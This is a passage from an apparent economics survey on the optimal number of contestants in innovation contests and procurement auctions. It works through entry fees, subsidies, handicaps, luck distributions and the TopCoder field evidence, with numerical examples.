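Which two firms the sponsor admits can matter more than whether it admits two or three. If the firms' costs are 1, 1.2 and 1.5 and the sponsor mistakenly leaves out the middle firm, its net cost is 174, which is more than it would have paid to admit all three. The sponsor also can't count on the cheapest firms being the ones that enter. Fullerton and McAfee proved that there is always an equilibrium in which they do, but other equilibria may exist. Once two firms have entered, a cheaper firm may stay out because what it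 could win against both of them wouldn't cover its fixed cost. In a two-firm contest, the firm left out can be up to a third cheaper than one of the entrants. With three contestants the largest possible gap is a seventh, and with ten it is about 1 percent. A small field therefore saves money if it contains the right firms, but it also suffers most from having the wrong ones. Fullerton and McAfee proposed auctioning the places to solve this problem.

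### When the sponsor should pay firms to enter

The ten-firm contest needed a small subsidy because the firms' expected winnings didn't cover their fixed costs. A two-firm contest needs a subsidy too if fixed costs are high enough.

Fu and Lu worked out when the designer should switch from charging contestants to subsidizing them. Their designer has a fixed budget and wants the most total effort, whereas Fullerton and McAfee's sponsor wants a fixed amount of research for the least money, but the two problems lead to the same conclusion. In a lottery contest with a budget of 100, the best fee for each of two contestants is 50 minus twice the fixed cost. A fixed cost of 5 gives the fee of 40 in the earlier example. At a fixed cost of 25, a quarter of the budget, the fee is zero. At a fixed cost of 40, the designer should give each contestant 30 and offer a prize of only 40. The contestants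 then put in 10 each, for a total effort of 20, and the other 80 of the budget covers their fixed costs. If the fixed cost is above 50, the designer can't afford a contest at all.

The turning point comes at a fixed cost of 25, where each contestant also spends 25 on trying to win. The designer should charge contestants when they spend more on competing than on the fixed cost of getting ready to compete, and pay them when they spend less. The same rule holds for two identical firms in Fullerton and McAfee's model. If each firm makes 50 draws at a cost of 1 per draw, the sponsor should charge for entry as long as the fixed cost is below 50.

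Fu and Lu thought this might explain the difference between military and civilian research. Developing a weapon often requires a large initial investment, and they cite Lichtenberg's 1988 work documenting the Pentagon's subsidies for contractors' own research. A firm on a civilian project can often reuse its equipment, so it loses less of its investment if it doesn't win, and an entry fee makes more sense. The explanation is plausible, but governments have other reasons to support military suppliers, such as keeping them in business for the next contract.

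The best number of contestants in this model is two, however large the subsidy. This also holds for a range of contests besides the lottery, as long as extra effort doesn't bring increasing returns in the competition. The same design also gets the most effort from each contestant, so the designer doesn't have to choose between individual and total effort.

### When the sponsor should invite only some of the willing

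In Fu and Lu's model, contestants arrive one at a time and each can see how many have already entered. With the right fee, the first two enter and the rest stay away, so the designer doesn't have to turn anybody down.

Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, studied contests in which firms must decide whether to enter without seeing who else is entering. Firms applying to an open innovation challenge are often in that position. If many firms are willing to compete, each may enter with only some probability, because entering is worthwhile against a few rivals but not against many. Fees and subsidies can change that probability, but they cannot coordinate which firms enter.

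Suppose 20 firms are willing to compete, the budget is 10, entry costs each firm 1.1, and each unit of effort costs the same however much effort a firm makes. Under the best rules for a field of 20, each firm has about an 11 percent chance of entering. An average of 2.2 firms enter, but about one time in ten none do, and at other times several firms pay the entry cost when two would have been enough. Expected total effort is 6.6. If the designer invites only two of the 20 and sets the best rules for them, expected total effort rises to 7.9.

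The designer has a reason to turn firms away even though they are identical and it can charge them for entry. By limiting invitations, it can tell 18 firms not to enter, which it cannot do with a fee.

But the result that two firms are best depends on assuming that each unit of effort costs a firm the same. Fu and colleagues also considered the case where each additional unit costs more than the last, as it would if the firm had to pay overtime or use less suitable staff. Spreading a given amount of effort over more firms then costs less. Under their rule, the designer adds firms until the budget per firm falls below a certain multiple of the entry cost, and the best number is either that many firms or one fewer. The multiple is smaller when costs rise more steeply, so the designer invites more firms.

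The table keeps the budget at 10 and the entry cost at 1.1, with 20 willing firms. The rows use different cost curves, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Cost of doubling a firm's effort | Best number to invite | Expected total effort | Expected total effort if only two are invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 2.8 times as much | 3 | 5.13 | 4.96 |
| 8 times as much | 7 | 4.97 | 3.15 |

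A designer who admits only two firms loses about 3 percent of the effort if costs rise moderately, and more than a third if they rise steeply. Admitting seven still excludes 13 willing firms, but it is a much looser limit than two.

Rising costs affect Fullerton and McAfee's calculation just as strongly. When identical firms pay an entry fee that leaves them breaking even, the sponsor's net cost equals their total spending. Suppose each draw costs a firm more than the last, so that x draws cost x²/50. Fifty draws still cost 50, and two firms still provide 100 draws for a net cost of 104. But ten firms making ten draws each would spend 2 apiece on research and 2 apiece on fixed costs, for a net cost of 40. No other number of firms would provide the 100 draws for less.

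Whether costs rise like this depends on the research. A firm that can rent more computers or hire more technicians at the going rate may be able to run its hundredth experiment as cheaply as its first. But if a firm's experiments all need the same few specialists, later ones will probably cost more, and a sponsor that wants 100 such experiments should spread them over more than two firms, even if it can charge every firm for entry.

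## The case for two contestants when suppliers bid on quality and price

In Fullerton and McAfee's model, admitting two firms is cheapest for the sponsor only if it can charge for entry. Che and Gale also arrive at two firms, but for a buyer that can't charge for entry. In their model, the buyer invites suppliers to innovate, and each supplier names a price once the work is done. The World Bank buys power plants in a broadly similar way, with contractors competing on technical proposals and price.

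### The contests a buyer can run

Each supplier in the model chooses the quality of its innovation. Higher quality costs more, and luck plays no part, so a supplier gets exactly the quality it pays for. It bears this cost whether or not it makes a sale. The buyer measures quality by how much money the innovation is worth to it, and takes the offer that gives it the largest surplus, which is quality minus price.

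The buyer has little choice about how to pick the winner, because no court can verify quality. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) describes two promises that suppliers therefore couldn't rely on. A buyer that promised to give quality double weight could still choose the cheaper offer and claim that the other innovation was poor. A buyer that promised to pay the winner according to its lead over the runner-up could pay less by exaggerating the runner-up's quality. Suppliers can only count on the buyer to take the offer that suits it best and pay the price asked.

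The British Parliament tried to tie a prize to quality in 1714. It offered £10,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within 60 nautical miles, £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30. The clockmaker John Harrison succeeded with a marine chronometer, but astronomers dominated the prize committee and tried to withhold his money.

The buyer can limit the prices that suppliers may ask. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler describe Che and Gale's class of contests as those in which the buyer announces a set of allowed prices and commits to paying whichever of them the chosen supplier asks for. The contest is a research tournament with a fixed prize if the set contains a single price, and an auction if it contains every price. A price ceiling falls in between. The buyer also decides whom to invite, and Che and Gale found that an auction with two invited suppliers is optimal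 in a large class of contests.

### How two suppliers bid

Suppose an innovation of quality x costs a supplier x²/2. The efficient choice is a single innovation of quality 1, because any further quality would cost more than it is worth. This innovation is worth 1 and costs 0.5, so it creates a surplus of 0.5.

When two such suppliers compete in the auction, each can raise its quality and price by the same small amount without changing its chance of winning, because the gap between quality and price stays the same. The higher price brings in extra revenue only if the supplier wins, but at quality x, each extra unit of quality costs x whether it wins or not. The supplier therefore keeps raising both until its chance of winning equals x. For example, a supplier with an innovation of quality 0.6 must make an offer that wins 60 percent of the time.

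As in the all-pay auction, suppliers randomise among offers that all break even on average. The chance of winning times the price must therefore equal the cost:

x × price = x²/2, so price = x/2.

The buyer thus pays half of the innovation's value and keeps the other half. Doubling the cost of research would not change the price for a given quality, but suppliers would aim for lower quality.

A supplier offering quality x wins with probability x only if its rival offers less than x with probability x. Each supplier's quality is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The higher of the two qualities averages 2/3, and the buyer's expected surplus is half of that, or 0.333.

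*All Pay Quality-Bids in Score Procurement Auctions* (Kovenock and Lu, 2020) proves that when suppliers have private costs, it makes no difference whether they see each other's innovations before naming a price. The same is true in this example. If the suppliers saw each other's innovations, the one with the better innovation would charge the difference in quality between the two, leaving the buyer with the value of the worse one, which also averages 0.333.

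### Why a third supplier makes the offers worse

With n suppliers, a supplier offering quality x must beat n − 1 rivals, but still has to win with probability x. If F(x) is the probability that a given supplier offers x or less, then

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x, which gives F(x) = x^(1/(n−1)).

Effort in the all-pay auction follows the same distribution, with 100 in place of 1, so the best quality averages n/(2n − 1). The buyer keeps half:

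buyer's expected surplus = n/(2(2n − 1)).

A fixed prize gives the buyer a slightly lower surplus. If two suppliers compete for a prize P, they again earn nothing on average, so F(x)P = x²/2 and F(x) = x²/(2P). The higher of the two qualities averages 0.8√(2P), and the buyer's surplus is 0.8√(2P) − P. The best prize is 0.32, which buys an average quality of 0.64 and leaves the buyer 0.32. The table shows both calculations for larger fields.

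| Suppliers | Average quality per supplier | Average quality of the winner | Cost of the losers' research | Buyer's surplus, auction | Buyer's surplus, best fixed prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.086 | 0.300 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.086 | 0.286 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.526 | 0.085 | 0.263 | 0.238 |
| Very many | near 0 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.222 |

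The number of suppliers matters more here than the type of contest. A buyer does better with a fixed prize and two suppliers than with the ideal auction and three.

Adding a third supplier lowers the winner's quality from 0.667 to 0.6. The buyer now gets the best of three innovations instead of two, which would raise the winner's quality to 0.75 if all three suppliers chose quality as the first two did before. But each supplier has a smaller chance of recovering what it spends, so all of them aim lower. If research were a matter of luck, an extra attempt might turn up something the others had missed, but here either of the original suppliers could have produced the same quality if the buyer had given it enough reason to spend.

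The losers' wasted work, a common objection to crowded contests, explains very little of the fall in the buyer's surplus when a third supplier joins. With two suppliers, the surplus is 0.167 below the efficient 0.5. Half of this shortfall is the cost of the loser's research, and the other half arises because the winner usually stops short of quality 1. A third supplier lowers the surplus by another 0.033, of which only 0.002 is extra spending by losers and the rest comes from the winner's lower quality.

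Two suppliers are also better for the buyer than three with other cost curves, provided that the first bit of quality costs next to nothing and each further bit costs more than the last. A supplier whose offer wins with probability t chooses a quality and a price that depend on t and its own costs, but not on the number of rivals. A higher t means a better offer for the buyer. Whatever the exact costs, the winning offer has a t of 0.5 or less 25 percent of the time with two suppliers, 35 percent with three and 46 percent with ten, so adding suppliers makes poor winning offers more common.

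All this assumes that identical suppliers behave alike. If a third supplier instead does nothing, as can happen in the all-pay auction, inviting it makes no difference.

If the risk of losing makes suppliers aim lower, the buyer could offer to repay the loser's costs. Kovenock and Lu compared bidding with and without this repayment for two suppliers with private costs. Repaying the loser tends to raise quality, but it costs the buyer more than the improvement is worth.

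### Why the buyer needs a second supplier

A lone contestant does no research for a fixed prize, but in the auction it does the efficient amount. It makes an innovation of quality 1 at a cost of 0.5, charges just under 1 for it, and keeps almost the whole surplus. The buyer needs a second supplier to bring down the price. Threatening in advance to refuse any offer that leaves the buyer less than 0.4 would not be credible, because once the innovation exists, the buyer would do better to accept a smaller gain than to get nothing.

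In this model, two is the best number of suppliers only because the buyer can't charge for entry. With an entry fee, the buyer could invite one firm, charge it 0.5 in advance and then pay it 1 for the innovation, which would leave the buyer with the full efficient surplus. This might be hard to do in practice, because the supplier would have to trust the buyer not to haggle after taking the fee.

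Fullerton and McAfee's result depends on the opposite assumption. Their sponsor pays a fixed prize, so it needs a second firm to get any research done. If it can't charge a fee, it should usually admit more firms, because luck weakens competition between two firms and leaves them a profit that a third would compete away. In Che and Gale's auction, the best offer always wins, so two identical suppliers already earn no profit for a third to compete away.

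The cost of admitting a third contestant also differs between the two models. In Fullerton and McAfee's tournament, if there is a fee and the firms are identical, with costs that rise in proportion to their research, the sponsor loses only the third firm's fixed cost. That loss is zero if taking part is free. In the auction example, the third supplier reduces the buyer's surplus by a tenth even though taking part is free.

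### When one supplier is better than the other

Suppose one of the two suppliers can now produce any quality at half the cost, so that quality x costs it x²/4. This change lowers the buyer's surplus.

The weaker supplier cannot afford to offer the buyer a surplus of more than 0.5, even if it is certain to win. The stronger supplier can match that offer with an innovation of quality 2 at a price of 1.5. The innovation costs it 1, so it can guarantee itself a profit of 0.5, and any other offer it makes must earn as much on average. Some of its offers leave the buyer almost nothing and win only if the weaker supplier has done no research. For these offers to earn 0.5, the weaker supplier must do no research about 71 percent of the time. The buyer's expected surplus is 0.276, compared with 0.333 from two weak suppliers. If the buyer had a second weak supplier available and no other remedy, it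 would do better to leave the strong one out.

Che and Gale's remedy is to invite the two most efficient suppliers and handicap the better one, which the buyer can do by capping the price it may charge. Kaplan and Wettstein (2010), in *The Optimal Design of Rewards in Contests*, show how to find the cap that removes its profit. To match an offer of 0.5 at a capped price of p, the strong supplier has to provide quality 0.5 + p. It earns nothing from this if the price only covers the cost:

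p = (0.5 + p)²/4, which gives p = 0.086.

With this cap, the weaker supplier no longer gives up. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) describes the same effect in a broader set of contests, where handicapping the more efficient player makes the other compete more aggressively.

| Suppliers | Buyer's surplus | Strong supplier's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak | 0.333 | – | 0.333 |
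| One strong, one weak, no handicap | 0.276 | 0.500 | 0.776 |
| One strong, one weak, strong supplier's price capped | 0.362 | 0 | 0.362 |
| Two strong | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |

The handicap helps the buyer but is very wasteful. It raises the buyer's surplus by about 0.09 and leaves the strong supplier 0.5 worse off, so total surplus falls by more than half. The efficient quality for the strong supplier's innovation is 2, but under the cap it never exceeds 0.59. The buyer can even choose the worse innovation, since it would prefer quality 0.5 from the strong supplier at the capped price to quality 0.8 from the weak one at a price of 0.4. If the buyer could instead charge the strong supplier an entry fee of 0.5, it could leave the price uncapped and collect the whole surplus of 0.776.

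A badly set cap can leave the buyer worse off than no cap. With a cap of 0.2, the buyer's surplus is 0.310, which is still higher than with no cap. With a cap of 0.04, the strong supplier becomes the one that often gives up, and the surplus drops to 0.246. The buyer has to know both suppliers' costs to set the cap well, but it can run an auction between identical suppliers without knowing their research costs.

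The buyer must also be allowed to treat suppliers differently, which public agencies may find difficult. Kaplan and Wettstein proposed a reward that depends on the quality of both innovations, so the same rule applies to everyone. In their example, it gives the buyer 0.233, compared with 0.220 under Che and Gale's handicap. But a buyer could use this reward only if it could prove quality in court. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, studied suppliers with different areas of expertise and found that an auction is optimal if the buyer can discriminate between them. Otherwise, the buyer may prefer a fixed prize, because the auction can leave the suppliers more profit.

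### What happens when the assumptions fail

Che and Gale assume that everyone knows everyone's costs. If suppliers know only their own, an extra bidder might turn out to have the lowest costs, so the buyer has a reason to invite more. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) analyses this case for a buyer that can write quality into a contract. As in Che and Gale's auction, quality falls as bidders are added, because each wins less often. But under a mild assumption, a buyer that treats all the bidders it admits alike should admit either one or all of them, so two is the best number only when just two are available. The buyer should admit one when suppliers' costs hardly differ, to avoid paying for duplicated investment, and all of them when the differences matter enough.

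Private information also changes the advice on handicaps, which Che and Gale use to make an unequal contest more even. In *Innovation Contests* (Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2014), two contestants draw their abilities from the same distribution and keep them secret. Under some conditions, the designer gains by offering one of them a larger prize, even though it has no reason to think either is better.

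Two identical suppliers also have a strong reason to collude, because they earn nothing on average by competing. One could stay out while the other made an innovation of quality 1 and charged its full value, leaving the buyer with nothing. The suppliers could then split a profit of 0.5. If three suppliers would find it harder to keep an agreement, the buyer might invite a third as insurance, since this reduces the buyer's surplus by only 0.033 when all three compete. On these figures, the buyer would break even if the third supplier reduced the chance of collusion by about 10 percentage points.

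The model also has only one buyer, so a losing innovation is worthless. If suppliers can sell elsewhere, they recover some of their costs even when they lose, and an extra rival should discourage them less. But the buyer may then lose the best innovations to other customers. In the 1860s the billiards firm Phelan & Collander advertised $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. John Wesley Hyatt invented celluloid, but he patented it instead of claiming the prize and licensed it for products ranging from film to dental plates.

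The most important assumption is probably that luck plays no part in quality. Ding and Wolfstetter consider the opposite extreme, in which a supplier pays for one random draw and has no other influence on quality. Suppose a draw costs 0.05 and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A fixed prize of 0.10 is enough to make two suppliers take part. The better of their innovations is worth 0.667 on average, so the buyer's expected surplus is 0.567 after paying the prize. In an auction without entry fees, the better supplier charges for its lead over the other, so the buyer gains only the value of the worse innovation, which averages 0.333. The auction matches the fixed prize only if the buyer can recover the suppliers' profits through an entry fee.

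If the buyer uses the auction anyway and can't charge a fee, it should admit more than two suppliers. Each supplier makes one draw however many rivals it has, as long as it expects to cover the cost, so adding a third doesn't discourage the others. The third supplier raises the average value of the second-best innovation, and therefore the buyer's surplus, from 0.333 to 0.5.

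## The case for open entry, and how luck changes the answer

When nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, a third contestant may try something that the first two would not have thought of, even if they were paid to work harder. In 2000 the Canadian mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help in finding gold at a disappointing mine in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part, and Boudreau and colleagues report that the contest led to the discovery of 44 productive new targets. A larger prize for two geologists might not have produced that result.

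Fullerton and McAfee's model treats ten draws by one firm as equal to one draw by each of ten firms, so it leaves out any benefit from spreading draws across firms. In Taylor's model, extra firms help most when each has time for only one draw. The argument for open entry is that real contestants are often in a similar position, because each has one main idea and spending more on it doesn't produce a second.

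Terwiesch and Xu (2008) model this benefit and the loss of effort together in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*. One of their examples was InnoCentive, a company that posted its clients' scientific problems to 95,000 registered scientists, usually for a reward of $10,000 to $50,000. They observed that an R&D department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ones.

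### Three kinds of project

In Terwiesch and Xu's model, the quality of an entry has three parts:

quality = expertise + θ ln(effort) + luck.

The number θ measures how much effort matters. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer upper tail, and μ measures its spread. Because the full model is hard to solve, Terwiesch and Xu studied three kinds of project, each with one part missing or simplified.

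In an ideation project, such as designing a new ring binder, the contestants are equally skilled and each submits one idea. Luck is how well the idea happens to suit the sponsor's taste. If a unit of effort costs 1, each of n contestants spends

effort = (θ/μ) × prize × (n − 1)/n².

This is the lottery contest when θ and μ are equal. Going from two contestants to ten cuts each one's effort by 64 percent, whatever the prize, which lowers quality by 1.02θ. But the luckiest of ten ideas is on average 1.61μ better than the luckier of two. If θ and μ are both 10, the sponsor loses 10.2 points of quality through lower effort and gains 16.1 through luck. If μ is 20 and θ is still 10, the loss is the same but the gain is 32.2.

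Terwiesch and Xu conclude that open entry is always best for ideation projects if the sponsor cares only about the best entry. This holds even if effort matters much more than luck. In that case, a large enough field would lower the best quality, because the loss from reduced effort would outweigh the gain from more entries. But contestants would stop entering before the field grew that large, because they would compete so hard that they would lose money.

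In a trial-and-error project, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, contestants run experiments and each submits their best result. When rivals join, each contestant runs fewer experiments, but the total rises, as in the lottery contest. Open entry is best here because more rivals leave each contestant less profit, as in Fullerton and McAfee's tournament without a fee.

Terwiesch and Xu also claim that the sponsor should charge no entry fee for either kind of project. Fullerton and McAfee's model contradicts this for trial-and-error projects, since research that costs the sponsor 116.7 with free entry can cost only 104 with two firms and a fee. The claim is more plausible for ideation projects, because two contestants would supply only two ideas however much the sponsor paid them.

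A sponsor may not need a contest for trial-and-error projects. Terwiesch and Xu find that if the sponsor's own experiments cost no more than the contestants', it should run them itself, since it can repeat them as often as it likes. For ideation projects, it can't replace a contest by asking its own staff to work harder.

The third kind is the expertise-based project, such as adapting a known chemical process to a new factory. Luck plays no part, but contestants differ in skill and each knows only its own. A larger field is more likely to include an exceptionally skilled contestant. Terwiesch and Xu thought that it would also lower every contestant's effort, so open entry would be best only if skill varied enough. For skill with a Gumbel distribution, they required its spread to be at least half of θ.

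All of this assumes that the sponsor uses only the best entry. If the sponsor cares about the average entry, Terwiesch and Xu advise restricting entry for all three kinds of project.

### Why a skilled contestant may work harder

Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018), in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, corrected a mistake in Terwiesch and Xu's analysis of expertise-based projects. In Terwiesch and Xu's formula, each contestant spends as much as it expects to win, so even the most skilled contestants make no profit. But a skilled contestant could make a profit by matching the quality of a weaker contestant's entry with less effort, so the formula can't describe an equilibrium.

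Körpeoğlu and Cho show that a new rival lowers a contestant's chance of winning, which discourages effort. But it also raises the likely strength of the runner-up, so a contestant that hopes to win has to produce something better. The second effect is larger for the most skilled contestants.

Suppose that quality equals productivity times effort, productivity is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the prize is 100 and a unit of effort costs 1. Under Körpeoğlu and Cho's formula, a contestant with productivity a then makes an effort of

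100 × (n − 1)/n × aⁿ⁻¹.

| Contestant's productivity | Effort, 2 contestants | Effort, 3 contestants | Effort, 4 contestants | Effort, 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 54 | 54.7 | 34.9 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 82.2 |

When a third contestant joins, everyone with productivity above 0.75 works harder and everyone below it works less. When a tenth joins, only about the top 1 percent work harder. But the winner in a field of ten is usually near the top of the productivity range, and the expected best quality rises from 25 with two contestants to 33 with three and 45 with ten.

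In the all-pay auction between identical contestants, by contrast, the expected best effort falls as the field grows. Both contests always reward the highest quality, so the difference comes from what contestants know and how much they vary. Another identical contestant adds no skill the field lacks, whereas a contestant of unknown skill might be the best in the field, and the sponsor can't find out without admitting them. If the sponsor could observe skill, it could admit only the two best, as Liu and colleagues recommend for a designer who wants the highest effort.

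The correction makes open entry best in more cases. Körpeoğlu and Cho give an example with Gumbel-distributed skill in which the sponsor gains from every added contestant even though the spread of skill is only 0.3θ, well below Terwiesch and Xu's threshold. They also show that open entry can be best for a sponsor who cares only about average quality. However, the most skilled contestants don't always make the most effort. When skill can substitute for effort, a contestant far ahead of the likely field may try less hard because it expects to win anyway.

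### Evidence from 9,661 software contests

Boudreau and colleagues tested for both lower effort and the benefit of parallel attempts in contests run by TopCoder, a company that produces software for clients through competitions. In its regular programming contests, entrants have 75 minutes to solve three problems. An automatic test checks each program, and entrants score more points for submitting a correct program sooner.

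TopCoder divides the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room gets the same problems, but entrants compete mainly against others in their room. The company tries to fill each room, but some people who register don't turn up, and they decide this without knowing the problems or their rivals. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms that worked on the same problem with different numbers of rivals, while controlling for the entrants' past ratings. From 2004 TopCoder also assigned entrants to rooms at random. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, each of which is one room working on one problem.

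They expected extra rivals to help most when it was unclear how to solve a problem. They measured this uncertainty using TopCoder's classification of problems into 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or sorting. About half the problems belonged to a single area, and these usually had a standard solution method. One asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combined several areas were less predictable. One asked for the probability of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed.

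The table gives the estimated change in score, in points, for each extra rival in the room. Problems were typically worth 250, 500 or 1,000 points.

| | All problems | One area of knowledge | Several areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Across all problems, an extra rival lowered the average score by about 1.6 percent. The best score barely changed, with an estimated effect of −0.9 that was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points, much more than the best score. One would expect this pattern if all entrants tried less hard but each added another chance of an outstanding result.

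On these estimates, going from 15 entrants to 20 would lower the best score by about 27 points on a problem from one area and raise it by about 11 on a problem from several. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues didn't test whether the gain on problems from several areas, the less predictable kind, differs from zero, so the evidence that extra rivals do less harm on those problems is stronger than the evidence that they help.

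Extra rivals also lowered the average score less on problems that combined several areas. Uncertainty seems to have both made extra attempts more valuable and limited the loss of effort. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a sponsor might wait until after the contest to reveal the number of participants, so that a large field discourages people less.

The study can't show whether two contestants are better than three, because 99 percent of the rooms had between 15 and 20. Boudreau and colleagues found a similar fall in the average score when they added other TopCoder contests with a wider range of room sizes, but they report no such check for the best score. Everyone also worked for the same 75 minutes, so contestants could vary only how hard they concentrated. A firm deciding whether to spend a year's research budget might react more strongly to another rival. Money wasn't the main attraction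 for many entrants. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and extra rivals lowered scores in the others too.

Körpeoğlu and Cho cite a later study of TopCoder, from 2012, as evidence that highly skilled contestants can work harder when rivals join. The large fall at the 90th percentile does not necessarily contradict this, because it is a fall in high scores, and the high scorers were not always the most skilled contestants. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that the fall may partly reflect the scoring system, since low scores can't drop below zero.

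### How the shape of luck affects effort

Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, give a general explanation of why uncertainty sometimes protects effort and sometimes undermines it. In their model, contestants are identical and output is effort plus luck. In equilibrium, they all make the same effort, so the luckiest wins. A little more effort changes the result only for a contestant who would otherwise have narrowly lost to their luckiest rival.

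With more rivals, the luckiest of them tends to be luckier. A contestant's effort depends on how likely it is to have about that much luck itself. If very good luck is rarer than moderate luck, a close finish with the best rival becomes less likely as the field grows, so each contestant makes less effort. If all levels of luck are equally common up to some maximum, effort doesn't depend on the number of rivals. If good luck is more common than bad, effort rises as rivals are added. That could happen in a routine task where most attempts come close to the best possible result and a few go badly wrong.

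John List and co-authors proved this condition on good draws for contests in which everyone knows the number of rivals, as Gerchak and He had done in 2003. Ryvkin and Drugov report that List and co-authors also tested it in experiments where good draws were rarer than, as common as, or more common than bad ones. Individual effort broadly followed the theory. Total effort rose with the number of contestants in all three cases.

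Adding contestants can raise or lower total effort, depending on how close the top two are likely to finish. If luck follows a bell curve, the two luckiest members of a large field tend to finish close together, so a little extra effort can still decide the contest. Extreme luck is much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, and the luckiest contestant tends to finish far ahead of the next. Extra effort is then unlikely to change the result, and each contestant may cut back so much that total effort falls as the field grows. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that this happens for a class of heavy-tailed distributions if the cost of effort doesn't rise too steeply.

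In one of their examples, luck exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x), and an effort of e costs e²/2. With a prize of 1, the total effort of n contestants is

2/(n + 1).

Total effort falls from 0.67 with two contestants to 0.50 with three and 0.18 with ten. A sponsor who wanted to maximize it would admit two, even though luck matters a great deal.

A sponsor who wants the best output may need the opposite advice. That example can't show how much the best output improves, because its average luck is infinite. Suppose instead that luck is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the prize is 0.25. Going from two contestants to ten then halves total effort, from 0.40 to 0.20, but nearly doubles the expected best output, from 2.9 to 5.7. Nearly all of that output comes from luck, so the lost effort barely reduces it.

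This assumes that luck adds to the value of what the sponsor receives. It does in an ideation project, because a design that happens to suit the sponsor is more valuable to the sponsor. But luck can also come from judges misreading the entries. An entry that wins this way is no better than the losing ones, so a larger field reduces effort without giving the sponsor anything to make up for it.

The best output can also rise, fall and rise again as contestants join. Ryvkin and Drugov give an example with Gumbel luck in which three contestants do better than any number from four to nine, but ten do slightly better than three. A sponsor who compared only three contestants with six would restrict entry and miss the small gain from admitting ten.

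To choose the number of contestants on this basis, a sponsor would have to know how luck is distributed in its field. Ryvkin and Drugov found that studies of real tournaments had treated luck as a nuisance and hadn't tried to estimate its distribution. But they cite evidence that the value of inventions is heavy-tailed. A heavy tail favours open entry if the sponsor wants one valuable invention, and restricted entry if it wants the most total effort.

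### A small charge on entrants

Even a sponsor who cares only about the quality of the best entry may do better by discouraging some contestants. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) studies contests in which people choose whether to enter, everyone is equally able, luck plays no part, and even the poorest entry costs something to prepare. It shows that charging every entrant a small fee and adding the money to the winner's prize raises the expected quality of the best entry. The result requires that, as quality rises, each further unit of quality adds a smaller percentage to the total cost, which is true when every unit costs the same.

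Suppose ten people could enter a contest with a prize of 100, where entering costs 5 and each unit of quality costs 1. Each person enters with a 28 percent chance, so 2.8 people enter on average. The expected best quality is 47.7, counting a contest without entries as zero. If the sponsor charges each entrant a fee of 3.3 and raises the prize to 111, its expected payment, net of fees, stays the same. The average number of entrants falls to 2.5, and the chance that nobody enters rises from 3.6 to 5.6 percent. The expected best quality still rises to 50.3, because entrants compete for a larger prize.

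The fee is a milder measure than a limit of two, and Ghosh and McAfee's proof covers only a small fee. The proof also doesn't answer the argument from parallel attempts. It assumes that contestants are equally able and that luck plays no part, so a person deterred by the fee could offer nothing that the others couldn't. If that person might have brought a new approach, the sponsor would have to weigh its value against the extra effort that the larger prize induces.

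Ghosh and McAfee find that a sponsor who cares about average quality, such as a website that publishes its users' answers, might even do better to pay people to enter. This holds when the cost of quality rises exponentially and the budget is large.

### Getting variety from a few contestants

The argument for open entry also assumes that additional contestants will try different approaches, which they may not. Letina and Schmutzler model the possible approaches to a problem as points on a line from 0 to 1. Nobody knows which approach is best, and an innovation is worth less the further its approach is from the best one. Two suppliers each choose an approach, and all approaches cost the same.

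Suppose that the best approach is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and that an innovation is worth 100 minus 80 times its distance from the best approach. If the buyer offers a fixed prize, both suppliers choose the middle. The supplier closer to the best approach wins, so each can improve its chances by moving towards the other. The buyer then gets two identical innovations, each worth 80 on average. If the suppliers had chosen 1/4 and 3/4, the better innovation would have been worth 90 on average.

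Letina and Schmutzler's solution is a bonus tournament, in which suppliers may ask for either of two prices and the buyer picks the better offer after seeing the innovations. A supplier can get the higher price only if its innovation is better than its rival's by at least the difference between the prices. It can't be that much better if both have tried nearly the same thing, so each has a reason to try a different approach.

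If the two prices are 0 and 40, for example, the suppliers choose 1/4 and 3/4. Half the time, the best approach lies between one supplier's approach and the nearer end of the line, and that supplier gets 40. Otherwise the buyer takes the better innovation for nothing. Each supplier expects to receive 10, which just covers its research if that costs 10. The buyer pays 20 on average and keeps 70. With a fixed prize of 20, the suppliers would also break even, but the buyer would keep only 60.

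Adding suppliers is a less effective way to get variety in this example. If four suppliers competed for a fixed prize, two would settle at 1/4 and two at 3/4. The buyer would get the same average value of 90 as in the bonus tournament, but would keep only 50 after covering four suppliers' costs.

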